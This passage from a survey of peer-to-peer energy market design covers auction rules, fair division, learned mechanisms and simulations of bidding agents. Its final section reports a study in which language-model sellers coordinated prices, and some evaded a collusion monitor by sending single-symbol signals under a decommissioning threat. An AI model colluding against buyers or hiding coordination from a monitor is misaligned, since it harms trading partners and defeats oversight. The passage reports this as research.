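A posted price also works less well when people trade several goods at once, and electricity at 2 pm is a different good from electricity at 7 pm. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (2017) proves that, if a buyer's values for combinations of M goods can take any form, a truthful mechanism with fixed prices cannot guarantee more than 1/2^M of the best achievable gain, or one eighth for three hours. A household that wants a few kWh in each hour is far from this worst case, but a car owner who needs a full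 charge by morning and has no use for half of one is closer to it.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism does not guarantee a balanced budget. Each participant reports a value or a cost, and the organiser carries out the set of trades with the largest total gain. Each participant pays for any loss its presence causes the others, or receives the gain it brings them.

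A seller has 1 kWh that costs them 10 ct, and a buyer values it at 20 ct. The buyer pays 10 ct, because without the buyer the seller would keep something worth 10 ct. The seller receives 20 ct, because without the seller the buyer would miss something worth 20 ct. The organiser therefore loses 10 ct, which equals the value the trade created.

A participant can't gain by misreporting because its own report affects whether it trades but not the price. If the price is 10 ct, a buyer that truthfully bids 12 ct for a kWh pays 10 ct, and it would lose the trade by bidding 9 ct. A buyer that values the kWh at 8 ct but bids 11 ct would pay 10 ct and lose 2 ct.

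The deficit is smaller relative to the total gain from trade in a bigger market. Suppose three buyers value 1 kWh at 20, 18 and 14 ct, and three sellers have costs of 10, 12 and 13 ct. All three pairs should trade, for a total gain of 17 ct. Under VCG each buyer pays 13 ct and each seller receives 14 ct, so the organiser loses 3 ct.

A fixed membership fee could cover the loss without affecting anyone's bid. With one buyer and one seller, a fee of 5 ct each would be enough. But they would also owe it on days when they have nothing worth trading, and on those days they would lose money by joining.

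*Incentive Compatibility in Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2019) applies VCG to electricity producers and consumers, and counts the budget as balanced if the organiser needs no subsidy, even if it keeps a surplus. By this definition, a single mechanism can meet all four demands if a condition called Market Power Balance holds, but in general none can. VCG usually fails to balance the budget once the model includes the physics of power flows.

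### McAfee's rule

Preston McAfee's rule of 1992 gives up a little efficiency instead. The organiser ranks buyers and sellers as in a double auction and finds the last pair that should trade. In the market with three buyers and three sellers, this pair is the buyer at 14 ct and the seller at 13 ct. The organiser drops the pair and uses its quotes as prices, so the other two buyers pay 14 ct each and the other two sellers receive 13 ct each. The community loses one trade worth 1 ct out of a possible 17 ct, and the organiser keeps a surplus of 2 ct.

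Nobody can gain by misreporting, because the households that trade don't set their own prices, and the dropped pair could trade only at a loss. If the dropped buyer bid 19 ct to get back in, the buyer at 18 ct would become the last in line and set the price at 18 ct, which is more than the kWh is worth to the buyer who bid 19 ct.

In the full version of the rule, the organiser first looks at the next pair in the ranking. Suppose a fourth buyer bids 12 ct and a fourth seller asks 15 ct. The midpoint, 13.5 ct, lies between the third pair's quotes, so all three pairs trade at 13.5 ct and no trade is lost. The organiser drops the third pair only if the midpoint falls outside that pair's quotes.

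The loss is small in large markets, because the dropped trade is the least valuable one, but a market with a single pair loses its only trade. The rule also works poorly where everyone has the same tariffs and costs, and a posted price is much better there. If twenty buyers would each pay 20 ct, twenty sellers would each accept 10 ct, and the organiser always dropped the last pair, nineteen buyers would pay 20 ct and nineteen sellers would receive 10 ct. The organiser would collect 190 ct and the households would gain nothing.

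| Rule, with one buyer at 20 ct and one seller at 10 ct | Outcome | Demand it fails |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | They trade, and the organiser loses 10 ct | No outside money |
| McAfee's rule, dropping the last pair | No trade | Efficient |
| Double auction at the midpoint | They trade at 15 ct if both are honest, but each gains by exaggerating | Truthful |
| Compulsory membership with fixed fees | They trade, but also pay when they have nothing to trade | Nobody loses by joining |

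The organiser can also choose between two rules at random. In the market with three pairs, VCG loses 3 ct and dropping the last pair earns 2 ct, so using VCG 40% of the time and dropping the pair 60% of the time breaks even on average. The organiser must set these odds from past data before the bids arrive, because odds that depended on the bids would give people a reason to misreport again.

*Transactive Energy System* (2019) describes payments that make a market efficient, truthful in the weaker sense and balanced, as long as participants cannot opt out once they know their own costs. A community could come close to this compulsory membership with a milder rule that asks members to commit in advance for a year. Each member could then expect to gain over the year, even if it lost on some days.

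*Incentive-compatible double auction for Peer-to-Peer energy trading* (Sim, Lee and Yoon) adapts a truthful auction to energy by accounting for transaction costs and for power losses that vary with the pair of households trading.

### Rules that accept approximate truthfulness

The theorem rules out a perfect market but does not imply large losses. Aldridge recounts laboratory experiments by Vernon Smith in 1962, in which double auctions came close to full efficiency with only a few traders who knew nothing about one another's values. In 1993 Gode and Sunder replaced the people with programs that bid at random but never at a loss, and these were almost as efficient as human traders. Both results concern the total gain from trade, which a market can achieve while dividing it very unevenly.

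Several recent designs therefore aim to be simple and only approximately truthful. In Singhal and Mitridati's market, the organiser announces a price for each product, such as energy in a given hour or standby capacity for the grid. Each household replies with the combination it would buy or sell at those prices. The organiser then adjusts the prices and asks again, using a machine-learning model to speed up the search for clearing prices, which took about 15 rounds in simulation. Owners can easily check their agent because they only need to judge whether its choice makes sense at the prices shown. Singhal and Mitridati acknowledge that simple unit prices leave room for manipulation, whereas VCG payments are truthful but hard to understand.

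Their prices may also fail to match supply and demand exactly, because some choices, such as whether to run an appliance, are all or nothing. They use a known mathematical bound to show that the resulting loss cannot exceed a measure of how far preferences depart from smoothness in the household where that departure is largest. The total gain grows as more households join but the bound does not, so the loss becomes negligible relative to the gain in a large community, though it could matter on a small street.

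*Automated Market Making for Energy Sharing* (2025) proposes a market without bids. A price curve converts metered supply and demand into a price, and members pay right after each exchange. The budget always balances. If each household takes the price as given, whatever raises its own profit also raises the community's expected gain from trading with the grid. That assumption is more realistic for a large community than for one with two or three big batteries, whose owners can move the price by holding back energy.

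Other markets fix a schedule the day before and settle any differences in real time. For these, *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) adds payments based on scoring rules, formulas that pay a forecaster most, on average, for reporting its real forecast. The mechanism is meant to be approximately truthful and to limit the penalties that honest participants pay.

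### Sharing the gain by contribution

A different approach is to let the community trade as one and divide the gain afterwards. Game theorists call this a cooperative game, and the best-known rule for dividing the gain is the Shapley value. It gives each member the average amount by which the total gain rises when that member joins, taken over all the orders in which members could join one at a time.

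In the three-household example, the seller has 6 kWh to spare and buyers A and B need 2.5 kWh each. The seller and either buyer together gain 25 ct, and all three together gain 50 ct. The two buyers gain nothing without the seller.

| Order of joining | Seller's credit | A's credit | B's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, A, B | 0 ct | 25 ct | 25 ct |
| Seller, B, A | 0 ct | 25 ct | 25 ct |
| A, seller, B | 25 ct | 0 ct | 25 ct |
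| B, seller, A | 25 ct | 25 ct | 0 ct |
| A, B, seller | 50 ct | 0 ct | 0 ct |
| B, A, seller | 50 ct | 0 ct | 0 ct |
| Average | 25 ct | 12.5 ct | 12.5 ct |

The result is the same as a local price of 15 ct. Giving every member an equal sum would require a price of 13.3 ct. The Shapley value gives the seller more because the seller is the only member that all the others need.

A division of the gain is stable, or in the core, if no group of members could do better by leaving and trading among themselves. In the example, the seller and A could make 25 ct without B, so B can't receive more than 25 ct of the 50, and the same limit applies to A. Any local price from 10 to 20 ct meets this condition, so the core prevents breakaways but doesn't determine which of these prices is fair.

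The nucleolus picks out one division. For each group, it measures the complaint, which is what the group could make alone minus what its members receive together. It makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. With 6 kWh for sale, it also gives 25, 12.5 and 12.5 ct. The methods diverge when energy is scarce:

| Seller's offer | Total gain | Core | Shapley value (seller, each buyer) | Nucleolus (seller, each buyer) |
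|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kWh | 50 ct | Each buyer gets 0 to 25 ct | 25 and 12.5 ct | 25 and 12.5 ct |
| 4 kWh | 40 ct | Each buyer gets 0 to 15 ct | 21.7 and 9.2 ct | 25 and 7.5 ct |
| 2.5 kWh | 25 ct | The seller gets everything | 16.7 and 4.2 ct | 25 and 0 ct |

In the last row, the Shapley value lies outside the core. The seller and A receive 20.8 ct between them but could make 25 ct by leaving B out, so a division that many people would call fair may not keep the community from splitting.

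The Shapley value and the nucleolus both remove the reward for holding back power. In an auction, a seller who offered 4 kWh instead of 6 could push the price to 20 ct and gain 40 ct. Under the Shapley value, offering less would cut its gain from 25 to 21.7 ct, and under the nucleolus its gain would stay at 25 ct. But neither method is truthful in general, because the organiser needs to know what each group could gain, which depends on costs that only the members know.

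### The cost of computing fair shares

Calculating the Shapley value requires the gain of every possible group of members. A community of N members has 2^N − 1 groups, which is 7 for three households, about a million for 20 and more than a billion for 30. Calculating each group's gain may require finding the best schedule for all its batteries. *Optimal Sharing and Fair Cost Allocation of Community Energy Storage* (2020) counted the calculations needed to divide costs among up to 20 buildings that share a battery. The Shapley value needed 2^N − 1. A rule that splits costs in proportion to what each building would pay alone needed only N + 1, and the nucleolus needed slightly more than that.

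That result is good for the nucleolus but is not a guarantee. *Aggregation-Based Datacenter Energy Management in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2017) notes that finding the nucleolus for N members can take on the order of 2^N optimisation problems in the worst case, since each round deals with only the next largest complaint. The least core stops after the first round and accepts any division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible. *Least cores in energy community games* (2025) gives an exact formula for this minimum, and bounds that need only the groups with one member missing, of which a 20-member community has 20.

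A program can also approximate the Shapley value, for instance by averaging each member's credit over a few thousand random joining orders. *Efficient Methods for Approximating the Shapley Value for Asset Sharing* (2023) reviews 40 studies of the Shapley value in energy. Most computed it exactly, which limits them to small communities. One modelled a community in southern Finland with up to 24 apartments, which can form almost 17 million different groups. *Fair Cost Allocation in Energy Communities* (2025) keeps the number of players small by treating each whole community as one player. A community whose battery saves the others a lot of money then receives a larger share of the savings.

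### Prices that give everyone the same percentage saving

Behrunani and colleagues' method finds fair prices for trade between energy hubs without examining every group. The proof discussed earlier shows that this trade never raises the hubs' total cost but can raise one hub's cost. The method models the trading as a two-level game. On the lower level, hubs choose how to run their equipment and how much to trade. On the upper level, the designer chooses prices that minimise the variance of the hubs' percentage savings.

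Payments between hubs cancel out in the total, so changing the prices doesn't change the lower-level decisions. The designer can therefore calculate the quantities once and adjust the prices afterwards. Two-level problems are usually harder to solve because each new price changes those decisions.

If a group of N hubs saves κ in total, the designer would like each hub to receive κ/N. Raising or lowering the price of a trade moves money between the two hubs involved, so prices can achieve this fair split as long as trades connect all the hubs, directly or through others.

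Each pair of hubs has a mediator, a program that sets the price between them. A central coordinator collects the hubs' percentage savings and announces the average. The mediator raises the price a little if the buyer saves more than the average and the seller less, and lowers it in the opposite case. Behrunani and colleagues prove that this procedure converges if the steps are small enough. No hub has to reveal its equipment or costs.

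In the three-household example, the daily bills without the market are again 100 ct for the seller and 200 ct for each buyer. At a price of 15 ct, the seller saves 25% and each buyer 6.25%. The mediators lower the price until everyone saves the same share, 10%, at 12 ct.

The simulation covered 24 hours and three hubs: a large industrial site that can generate power from gas, a medium-sized hub and a small residential hub. The industrial site sold power to the others in the evening and at night, when there was no sun. At a uniform price of 0.18 francs, all three gained, but the medium-sized hub, which only bought, gained far more than the industrial site. With the mediators' prices, which varied by pair of hubs and by hour, each hub saved close to the 2.5% that the network saved as a whole.

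The method assumes cooperation in two ways. First, the quantities stay the same at every price only because the hubs follow the plan with the lowest joint cost. In one simulation, an industrial site sells power at 0.10 francs, below its cost of production, which a selfish site would not do. Second, the mediators rely on the hubs to calculate and report their own savings. In the three-household example, if the seller reported only half its saving, the mediators would settle at 13.3 ct instead of 12, and the seller's real gain would rise from 10 to 16.7 ct. A selfish agent could learn to do this, so the prices are fair only if the reports are honest.

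### Evening out trade between richer and poorer households

Equal savings for individuals can still leave a social group behind, so Ruiz Irusta and Morales compare groups. They simulated 1,600 households on a standard test network, divided into three groups by level of energy poverty. Energy-rich households had peak loads of 5.1 kW, and 80% owned solar panels. In the middle group, peak loads were 3.9 kW and 20% owned panels. Energy-poor households had peak loads of 2.1 kW and no panels.

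Supply contracts, taken from a supplier in Luxembourg, set the limit on each household's bid. Most rich households had a dynamic tariff that follows the wholesale price, while 70% of poor households paid a flat 18.7 ct/kWh. All households received 14.2 ct/kWh for exports. Each matched pair traded at the average of its two bids.

In the base case, the community manager matches trades to maximise sellers' profit, which favours buyers with high bids. Which group loses out depends on the day's wholesale price. On 15 October 2022, dynamic prices were above the flat tariff, so poor households bid less and won fewer trades. On 8 July 2024, dynamic prices were below the flat tariff, so poor households bid more, and the widest gap from noon to 4 pm was between the rich and middle groups.

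Ruiz Irusta and Morales measure unfairness with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn one group's distribution of traded energy into another's. If three households in one group trade 2, 3 and 4 kWh and three in another trade 0, 0 and 1 kWh, the distance is (2 + 3 + 3) / 3 ≈ 2.7 kWh. Their model minimises the largest distance between any two groups. Compared with the base case, each group's profit may fall by no more than a fraction ε, and the community may not sell more to the supplier or waste more solar power.

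| Largest share of profit a group may give up (ε) | Unfairness, summed over 8 July 2024 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1,117 | |
| 1% | 1,083 | 3% |
| 5% | 1,001 | 10% |
| 20% | 933 | 17% |
| 100% | 907 | 19% |

A sacrifice of only 5% achieves more than half of the possible improvement. Ruiz Irusta and Morales report an average improvement of 23%, with the largest, 70.1%, at 6 pm. Midday, when the gaps were widest, improved least, with the distance at 2 pm falling from 166 to 154 kWh. No way of matching trades can change the fact that rich households own nearly all of the surplus, so they always find a buyer while everyone else competes for what they sell.

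They then added a non-profit solar plant that gives its power away within the community. With a 20 kW plant, unfairness fell by 52% over the day. It came close to zero only at 9 am and 6 pm, although they describe the result as a full elimination of unfairness. The size of the effect is also suspicious, because a 20 kW plant gives 1,600 households 12.5 watts each, and homes with rooftop panels can't differ by an average of 166 kWh of trade in an hour. The units in the paper probably don't match, so the percentages are more reliable than the amounts.

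The model took between 85 seconds and 26 minutes to solve each hour, compared with about two minutes for the base case. It alternates between two easier problems and may stop before reaching the best solution. It also assumes that bids are honest. Each pair trades at the average of its two bids, so a buyer gains by bidding lower as long as it still finds a match. The model counts energy traded, so a poor household that buys 3 kWh at a discount of 0.1 ct per kWh looks as well served as one that buys the same amount at a discount of 3 ct per kWh.

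### Letting a computer search for the rules

People designed all of these rules by hand. In automated mechanism design, which the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2003, a search algorithm looks for the rules instead. *Social Environment Design* (2024) describes the hope that a search can fit the rules to one setting and avoid some of the losses that impossibility theorems predict for rules meant to work in every setting.

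Recent work uses neural networks to design auctions. The best-known of these networks is RegretNet, which takes all the bids as input and outputs who gets what and who pays what. Training on simulated bidders adjusts the network to raise revenue while keeping regret low. Regret is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting while the others stay honest, so a truthful mechanism has zero regret. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) notes that training brings regret close to zero but does not guarantee zero regret.

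The same paper develops an alternative that is truthful by construction. An affine maximiser auction works like VCG, except that the organiser gives each bidder a weight and adds bonuses to some outcomes before choosing the best one. Honest bidding remains the best strategy for any fixed weights and bonuses, so an optimiser can adjust them freely. A community could use the weights to favour low-income members. However, this approach limits the search to a narrower range of rules.

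*Automatically improved VCG mechanism for local energy markets* trains a neural network on households' bids to correct VCG's deficit, which designers otherwise do by hand for each market. *Neural Double Auction Mechanism* (Suehara, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach from ordinary auctions to markets with both buyers and sellers, and trains for four desirable properties at once. When buyers' and sellers' private values overlap, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out meeting all four exactly, so training can only keep the violations small and determine which properties they affect.

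Fairness can be another training goal. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) adds two penalties to the economic objective, one for regret and one for missing a chosen value of Jain's index. In some runs, the network charged bidders almost as much as they valued their purchases. High revenue is not evidence of honest bidding here, and the paper evaluates these solutions by their regret on new data and by whether anyone would lose by taking part.

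A neural network can also replace the algorithm that finds the equilibrium while leaving the market rules unchanged. *Learning to Clear Peer-to-Peer Energy Markets* warns that replacing the algorithm's steps with learned ones may keep trades and prices from ever settling, and uses steps whose form guarantees that they settle.

### Do learned rules withstand dishonest bidders?

Researchers estimate regret, the most a trader could gain by bidding falsely, by starting from random false bids and improving each one step by step. If the search is too short, it misses the most profitable false bid, so the estimate is too low and the mechanism appears more truthful than it is.

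You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, repeated the search more thoroughly on several learned auctions. They first found the best lie about each item separately, and used these lies as starting points for a search over all the items together. In the test with three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder, they found:

| Learned auction | Regret with the original search | Regret with the better search |
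|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretNet's reported regret held up, and its designers had run the most thorough search for profitable lies of the three, with 1,000 starting points, while RegretFormer's had used one. RegretFormer's real regret was about 70 times the reported figure, and You et al. conclude that it probably earned its high revenue by giving up truthfulness. They also proved that the original search for ALGnet had failed, because lying about a single item gained a bidder more than the search had found for all ten.

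Checking every possible false bid is infeasible in energy markets, as it is in the one-sided auctions used in the tests. With 1,000 possible bids for each hour, a household that bids separately for 24 hours has 10^72 combinations. In the auction tests, a thorough search with the older method took 217 hours for ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, and better starting points cut this to 1.2 hours.

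A reinforcement-learning agent in a market that clears every 15 minutes can try a different bid 35,040 times a year. It could therefore find a weakness in the market rules that the designer's test missed, and its owner would have no reason to report it.

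## Simulations of pricing: learning agents, language models and tacit collusion

Proofs about equilibria do not establish which prices trading agents will actually reach, so researchers simulate markets of these agents and record the trades and each household's gain. The results depend heavily on how the agents learn and what information the programmer gives them.

### How a simulated market works

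Bose, Kremers and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning in local energy markets*, simulated 100 households that trade every 15 minutes. Some have solar panels or small units that generate heat and power together, and the others only consume. After each double auction, the market program notifies each agent whether its bid succeeded.

The agent receives the lowest and highest sensible prices, which come from German electricity tariffs, and a forecast of its own household's demand. It doesn't receive its neighbours' bids or costs. It sets its price by picking from a list in steps of 0.1 ct, and its reward is the profit from that period.

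The agents learn with the modified Erev–Roth algorithm, which imitates how people learn from experience. The agent keeps a score for every price on its list. After each round it updates the scores:

price it chose: new score = (1 − r) × old score + (1 − e) × profit

every other price: new score = (1 − r) × old score + e × old score / (number of prices − 1)

Here r sets how fast the agent forgets and e how much it experiments. The chance of choosing a price next time is that price's share of the total score. Suppose a seller can ask 12, 15 or 18 ct, each price has a score of 1, r is 0.1 and e is 0.2. It asks 15 ct, sells 1 kWh and earns 5 ct more than it would have from the feed-in tariff of 10 ct. The score for 15 ct rises to 4.9 and the other two stay at 1, so the seller has a 71% chance of asking 15 ct again. If it had failed to sell, that chance would have dropped to 31%.

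In Bose and colleagues' simulation, where 45% of households had solar panels, trading let the community cover up to 30% of its own consumption. The figure rose to 41.4% when households could also shift demand to other hours, assuming perfect next-day forecasts.

Many later simulations use bandit algorithms, which treat choosing a price like choosing which slot machine ("one-armed bandit") to play. The simplest, called ε-greedy, usually picks the price with the best average reward so far and occasionally picks one at random. Zhao and Liu scale the reward to lie between 0 and 1. With tariffs of 10 and 20 ct, a trade at 17 ct gives the buyer 0.3 and the seller 0.7, and a failed bid gives 0. More elaborate agents use neural networks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2021) report that their neural-network bidders, which also learn from their own results, did better in a local double auction than random-style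 bidders and several other learning methods.

### Learning agents under three auction rules

Zhao and Liu simulated 2,000 buyers and 2,000 sellers who traded in the same evening hour on 300 consecutive days. The supplier's tariffs were 5 and 11 ct, and agents could bid any whole number of cents from 0 to 14. Each agent used one of four bandit algorithms, chosen at random.

They compared three auctions. The first sets a uniform price where supply meets demand. The second leaves out the marginal participants and uses their quotes as prices, much like McAfee's rule. The third matches as many kWh as possible, charges each buyer its own bid, pays each seller its own ask, and lets the organiser keep the difference.

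For a fixed set of bids, the third auction always trades the most. In the earlier example, with buyers at 19, 17, 14 and 11 ct and sellers at 10, 13, 16 and 18 ct, a uniform price allows two trades, while volume matching allows four by pairing 19 with 18, 17 with 16, 14 with 13, and 11 with 10.

Once the agents had learned, however, they tended to trade more under the uniform-price auction, and the volume fluctuated less. This is probably because a buyer who pays its own bid gains by bidding lower, and a seller who receives its own ask gains by asking more, so some bids and asks no longer overlap. A designer who replays old bids under a new rule would miss this effect, because agents bid differently under different rules.

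The uniform-price auction also gave households the largest total gain. However, Zhao and Liu's welfare figure excludes the organiser's profit, which was highest under volume matching. If a community ran the auction itself and returned the profit to members, the uniform-price auction's lead would be smaller. The simulation has no batteries, so sellers could not store energy to sell at a better hour.

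Zhao, Feng and Liu continued this work in the 2023 journal article *Auction Design through Multi-Agent Learning in Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading*. Lotfi and colleagues cite it for the midpoint of the price band, which they use as a benchmark for language models.

### Four household strategies in three seasons

Wagner and colleagues tested fixed rules instead of learning agents, which makes it easier to see where the savings come from. Of their 33 households, 22 have solar panels. Eight of these also have a battery and an electric car, three have a battery but no car, and six have a car but no battery. In the first strategy, households bid at random inside the price band, and in the second they always bid at its edges. In the third, they adapt their prices and also charge the car from surplus solar power once the battery is full. The fourth adds rules about when to hold battery power in reserve.

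| Strategy, on a summer day | Community's energy cost | Gain from the local market | Average local price | Consumption covered locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bids | €62.38 | €10.28 | 14 ct | 58.5% |
| Bids at the edges | €59.92 | €12.73 | 22 ct | 58.5% |
| Adaptive bids, car charging | €39.06 | €12.74 | 16.4 ct | 73.6% |
| Adaptive bids, car charging, battery reserve | €38.21 | €14.40 | 12.7 ct | 70.8% |

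The largest saving, almost €21, came with the third strategy, which changed both the bidding and the use of batteries. Wagner and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of these two changes. But the gain from the local market barely changed, so the saving must have come from how households stored their own power.

Households with panels, a battery and a car benefited most, covering 50.6% of their consumption locally under the first two strategies and 92.2% under the third. Households with only panels stayed near 45% under every strategy. The fourth strategy's low prices helped households without panels but cost sellers money. Households with only panels lost the most, and those with panels and a battery lost the least.

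Prices moved as double-auction theory predicts. Under the fourth strategy they were about 30 ct in the morning, when few panels were producing, and fell to the feed-in tariff of 8 ct around midday. On the winter day, when panels produced about a sixth as much, the price reached 35 ct, just below the retail price of 36 ct. Households traded only 1.4% of their energy locally, and the community paid €367.05 whether they bid at the edges or adapted. On the spring day, bidding at the edges gained the community €23.59 and the fourth strategy €22.45. Sellers faced less competition in spring, so lower prices did not bring enough extra trade to offset the lost revenue.

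The third strategy raised battery use from 0.21 to 0.89 full cycles a day, and the costs don't include the extra wear. Wagner and colleagues also ran the random strategy only once, so its results could be partly due to chance.

### Bargaining between two households

Two households can also bargain directly instead of joining an auction. In *Automated Negotiation for Peer-to-Peer Electricity Trading in Local Energy Markets*, Etukudor, Couraud and colleagues (2020) designed agents that bargain over the next day's electricity. Each offer contains one price and four quantities, for the morning, afternoon, evening and night. The other agent accepts it, makes a counteroffer or ends the negotiation.

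Before the bargaining starts, each agent scores every possible package. A seller's score depends on its profit. A buyer's score combines a low cost with quantities that match the household's needs, and the owner decides how much weight each gets. Neither agent has access to the other's scores. In round k, an agent accepts any package that scores at least

highest score − (k / M)^(1/β) × (highest score − walk-away score)

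where M is the number of rounds after which it has conceded everything. An agent with β = 1 concedes steadily. One with a smaller β stays firm until near the end, a strategy that negotiation researchers call Boulware. If the highest score is 1, the walk-away score 0.4 and M is 10, the steady agent accepts 0.7 after five rounds, while an agent with β = 0.2 still demands 0.98.

Etukudor and colleagues modelled a rural Indian community with an unreliable grid. One seller with solar panels and a battery bargained separately with three buyers who needed the same amount of electricity but weighted price differently. On a cloudy day, the only feasible deal was 0.75 kWh in the evening. The buyer that gave price the most weight got the lowest price but also ran the greatest risk of no deal. Neighbours can therefore pay different prices for the same power, which can't happen in an auction with one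 common price.

Etukudor and colleagues measure fairness by how close a deal is to the Nash bargaining solution (distinct from the Nash equilibrium), which maximises the product of the two agents' scores. In their sunny-day example, the buyer got a high score and the seller a low one. The Nash bargaining solution would have been a deal at the highest price, because a buyer whose needs are met loses little of its score when the price rises. This measure depends on how the programmer weighs money against energy.

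*Automated Peer-to-peer Negotiation for Energy Contract Settlements in Residential Cooperatives* (Chakraborty, Baarslag and Kaisers, 2019) describes agents that negotiate energy loans between households with batteries. No money changes hands, and the agents agree on the quantity and when the borrower will return it. In one example, a household that needs 1 kWh immediately asks for 0.5 kWh and offers to return it two hours later. The other refuses and offers 1 kWh to be returned after four hours, which the first accepts. Each agent prefers loans that waste little energy in the batteries and reduce trade with the outside supplier.

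In a simulated week with nine households, 80% of bargaining sessions ended in a deal when agents picked partners at random, and 85% did when agents learned which partners had led to fairer deals. Every household did better, by its own criteria, than when it ran its battery alone. But in a separate four-day test of all possible pairs, three of the nine households never reached a deal, so a scheme that relies on bargaining may leave some members out.

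The highest power flow between the community and the outside grid rose from 2.40 to 6.34 kW, although the average peak fell from 0.39 to 0.36 kW. Chakraborty and colleagues consider 6.34 kW safe for their network and note that the agents had no reason to avoid peaks. They suggest adding a peak price to the agents' scores where congestion is likely.

### Language models as bidders

Lotfi and colleagues used language models as traders in a k-double auction with k = 0.5. Ten buyers and ten sellers traded for 100 rounds, each representing a day. The supplier's tariffs were 10 and 20 ct, and total supply equalled total demand. Sellers had no production costs or batteries, and every household kept the same role. All 20 agents used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt described earlier also named the type of auction and asked for a short explanation with each bid.

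For comparison, the same market was run with random bidders and with ε-greedy agents. The language models bid inside the price band from the first round. For about 40 rounds they traded more than the ε-greedy agents, which were still trying extreme prices. After that, the two traded similar amounts. The ε-greedy agents' price settled at about 16.5 ct. The language models' price climbed from about 14 to 18 ct and was still rising at the end, raising the sellers' share of the gain from about 40% to 80%.

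Lotfi and colleagues explain that prices rise because the buyers' alternative is more expensive. A buyer that fails to trade pays the supplier 20 ct, so it accepts 17 ct rather than lose the trade. Sellers take each sale as a sign that they can ask slightly more in the next round.

The same reasoning could equally explain a falling price. A seller who fails to trade receives only 10 ct, so it should accept 13 ct rather than lose the trade, and buyers should take each purchase as a sign that they can bid slightly less. Supply equals demand and 15 ct is halfway between the tariffs, so the alternatives to trading don't explain why the price rose instead of falling. The model may have bargained harder as a seller than as a buyer. Researchers could check this by swapping the buyer and seller labels, so that the same agents face the same numbers in the opposite role.

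Lotfi and colleagues also describe the price as rising "above the Nash equilibrium", meaning the midpoint price, 15 ct. But 18 ct can also be an equilibrium price when supply equals demand, as the game theory showed. The ε-greedy agents, which use no language model, also settled above 15 ct.

The agents may not have been at an equilibrium. An average of 18 ct could come from buyers bidding 19 ct and sellers asking 17 ct, and then any buyer could get a lower price by bidding less. The steady rise also shows that the agents hadn't settled on a strategy. The increasingly unequal split of the gain isn't evidence of collusion. With supply equal to demand, a seller who undercuts the others gains nothing, so a high price can last without any threat of retaliation.

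A market with one more seller would be a better test. With eleven sellers and ten buyers, theory predicts a price of 10 ct. If the language models kept the price at 18 ct, they would be failing to compete, and researchers could investigate why.

In a second experiment, a third of the agents used each strategy, and Lotfi and colleagues raised the tariffs to 17 and 27 ct after the agents had learned. Before the change, the language models and the ε-greedy agents had earned similar amounts. Afterwards, the ε-greedy agents did worse than random bidders because they kept choosing prices that had worked under the old tariffs, while the language models' results hardly changed.

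The comparison favours the language models because their prompt contains the new tariffs, while the ε-greedy agents get no such information. The random bidders also benefit, since they draw from the new band. An ε-greedy agent that learned positions within the band, such as "70% of the way up", would probably have adapted as well.

The results come from one small model of a market in which each participant either always buys or always sells. A household that sells at noon and buys in the evening would gain from a high price when selling and lose from it when buying. Lotfi and colleagues also warn that the most capable models run in the cloud, so households would have to send their data to an outside company. They suggest adding noise to the data or running a small model at home.

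### A market with one competitive price

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a market with only one competitive price. They repeated Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers had different values for a good and eleven sellers had different costs, all between $0.75 and $3.25. Supply met demand at $2.00, with six trades per round. The agents took turns making offers for five rounds, and each had access only to its own value or cost, the offers so far and its own past results. Struski and colleagues ran the experiment ten times with each model.

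| Traders | Average price, first round | Average price, fifth round | Trades, fifth round | Share of possible gain, fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.33 | $2.13 | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.00 | $1.82 | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.94 | $2.24 | 4.1 | 72% |
| Smith's human traders | $1.80 | $2.03 | 6 | not reported |

Prices fell with both OpenAI models and rose with Gemini, so there was no common drift in favour of sellers. Lost trade was the larger problem. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by a cent at a time without closing the deal, and in one round they achieved only 36% of the possible gain. The smallest model did best, although Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to compare model sizes.

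They conclude that high prices among language models are harder to interpret as collusion, because the models don't reliably find the competitive price anyway. If a model haggles too long in a local energy market, its owner and the neighbour it was bargaining with have to trade with the supplier at worse prices.

### Sellers that can exchange messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five language-model sellers traded metal with five buyers for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the sellers $80 and was worth $100 to the buyers. Each agent could trade one lot per round, at the average of the matched bid and ask. In most sessions, the sellers could coordinate openly by sending one another a message every round. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, read the sellers' reasoning and scored how much they were trying to coordinate.

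| Sellers' situation | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with a monitor | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

The pressure came from a note in which the company's chief executive threatened to decommission any agent that didn't keep its profit margins healthy. The monitor, another agent, read the messages and limited sellers to five characters per message if it found strong evidence of collusion. Some sellers then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, which others could read as a signal to lower the price. The monitor reduced coordination, but had little effect on prices when the sellers were also under pressure.

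Any price from $80 to $100 is competitive in Agrawal and colleagues' market, because supply equals demand, all sellers have the same cost and all buyers have the same value. The coordination scores are therefore better evidence of collusion than prices above the $90 that they treat as competitive. The price difference between sessions with and without messages is small enough to be due to chance, but the effect of pressure is much clearer.

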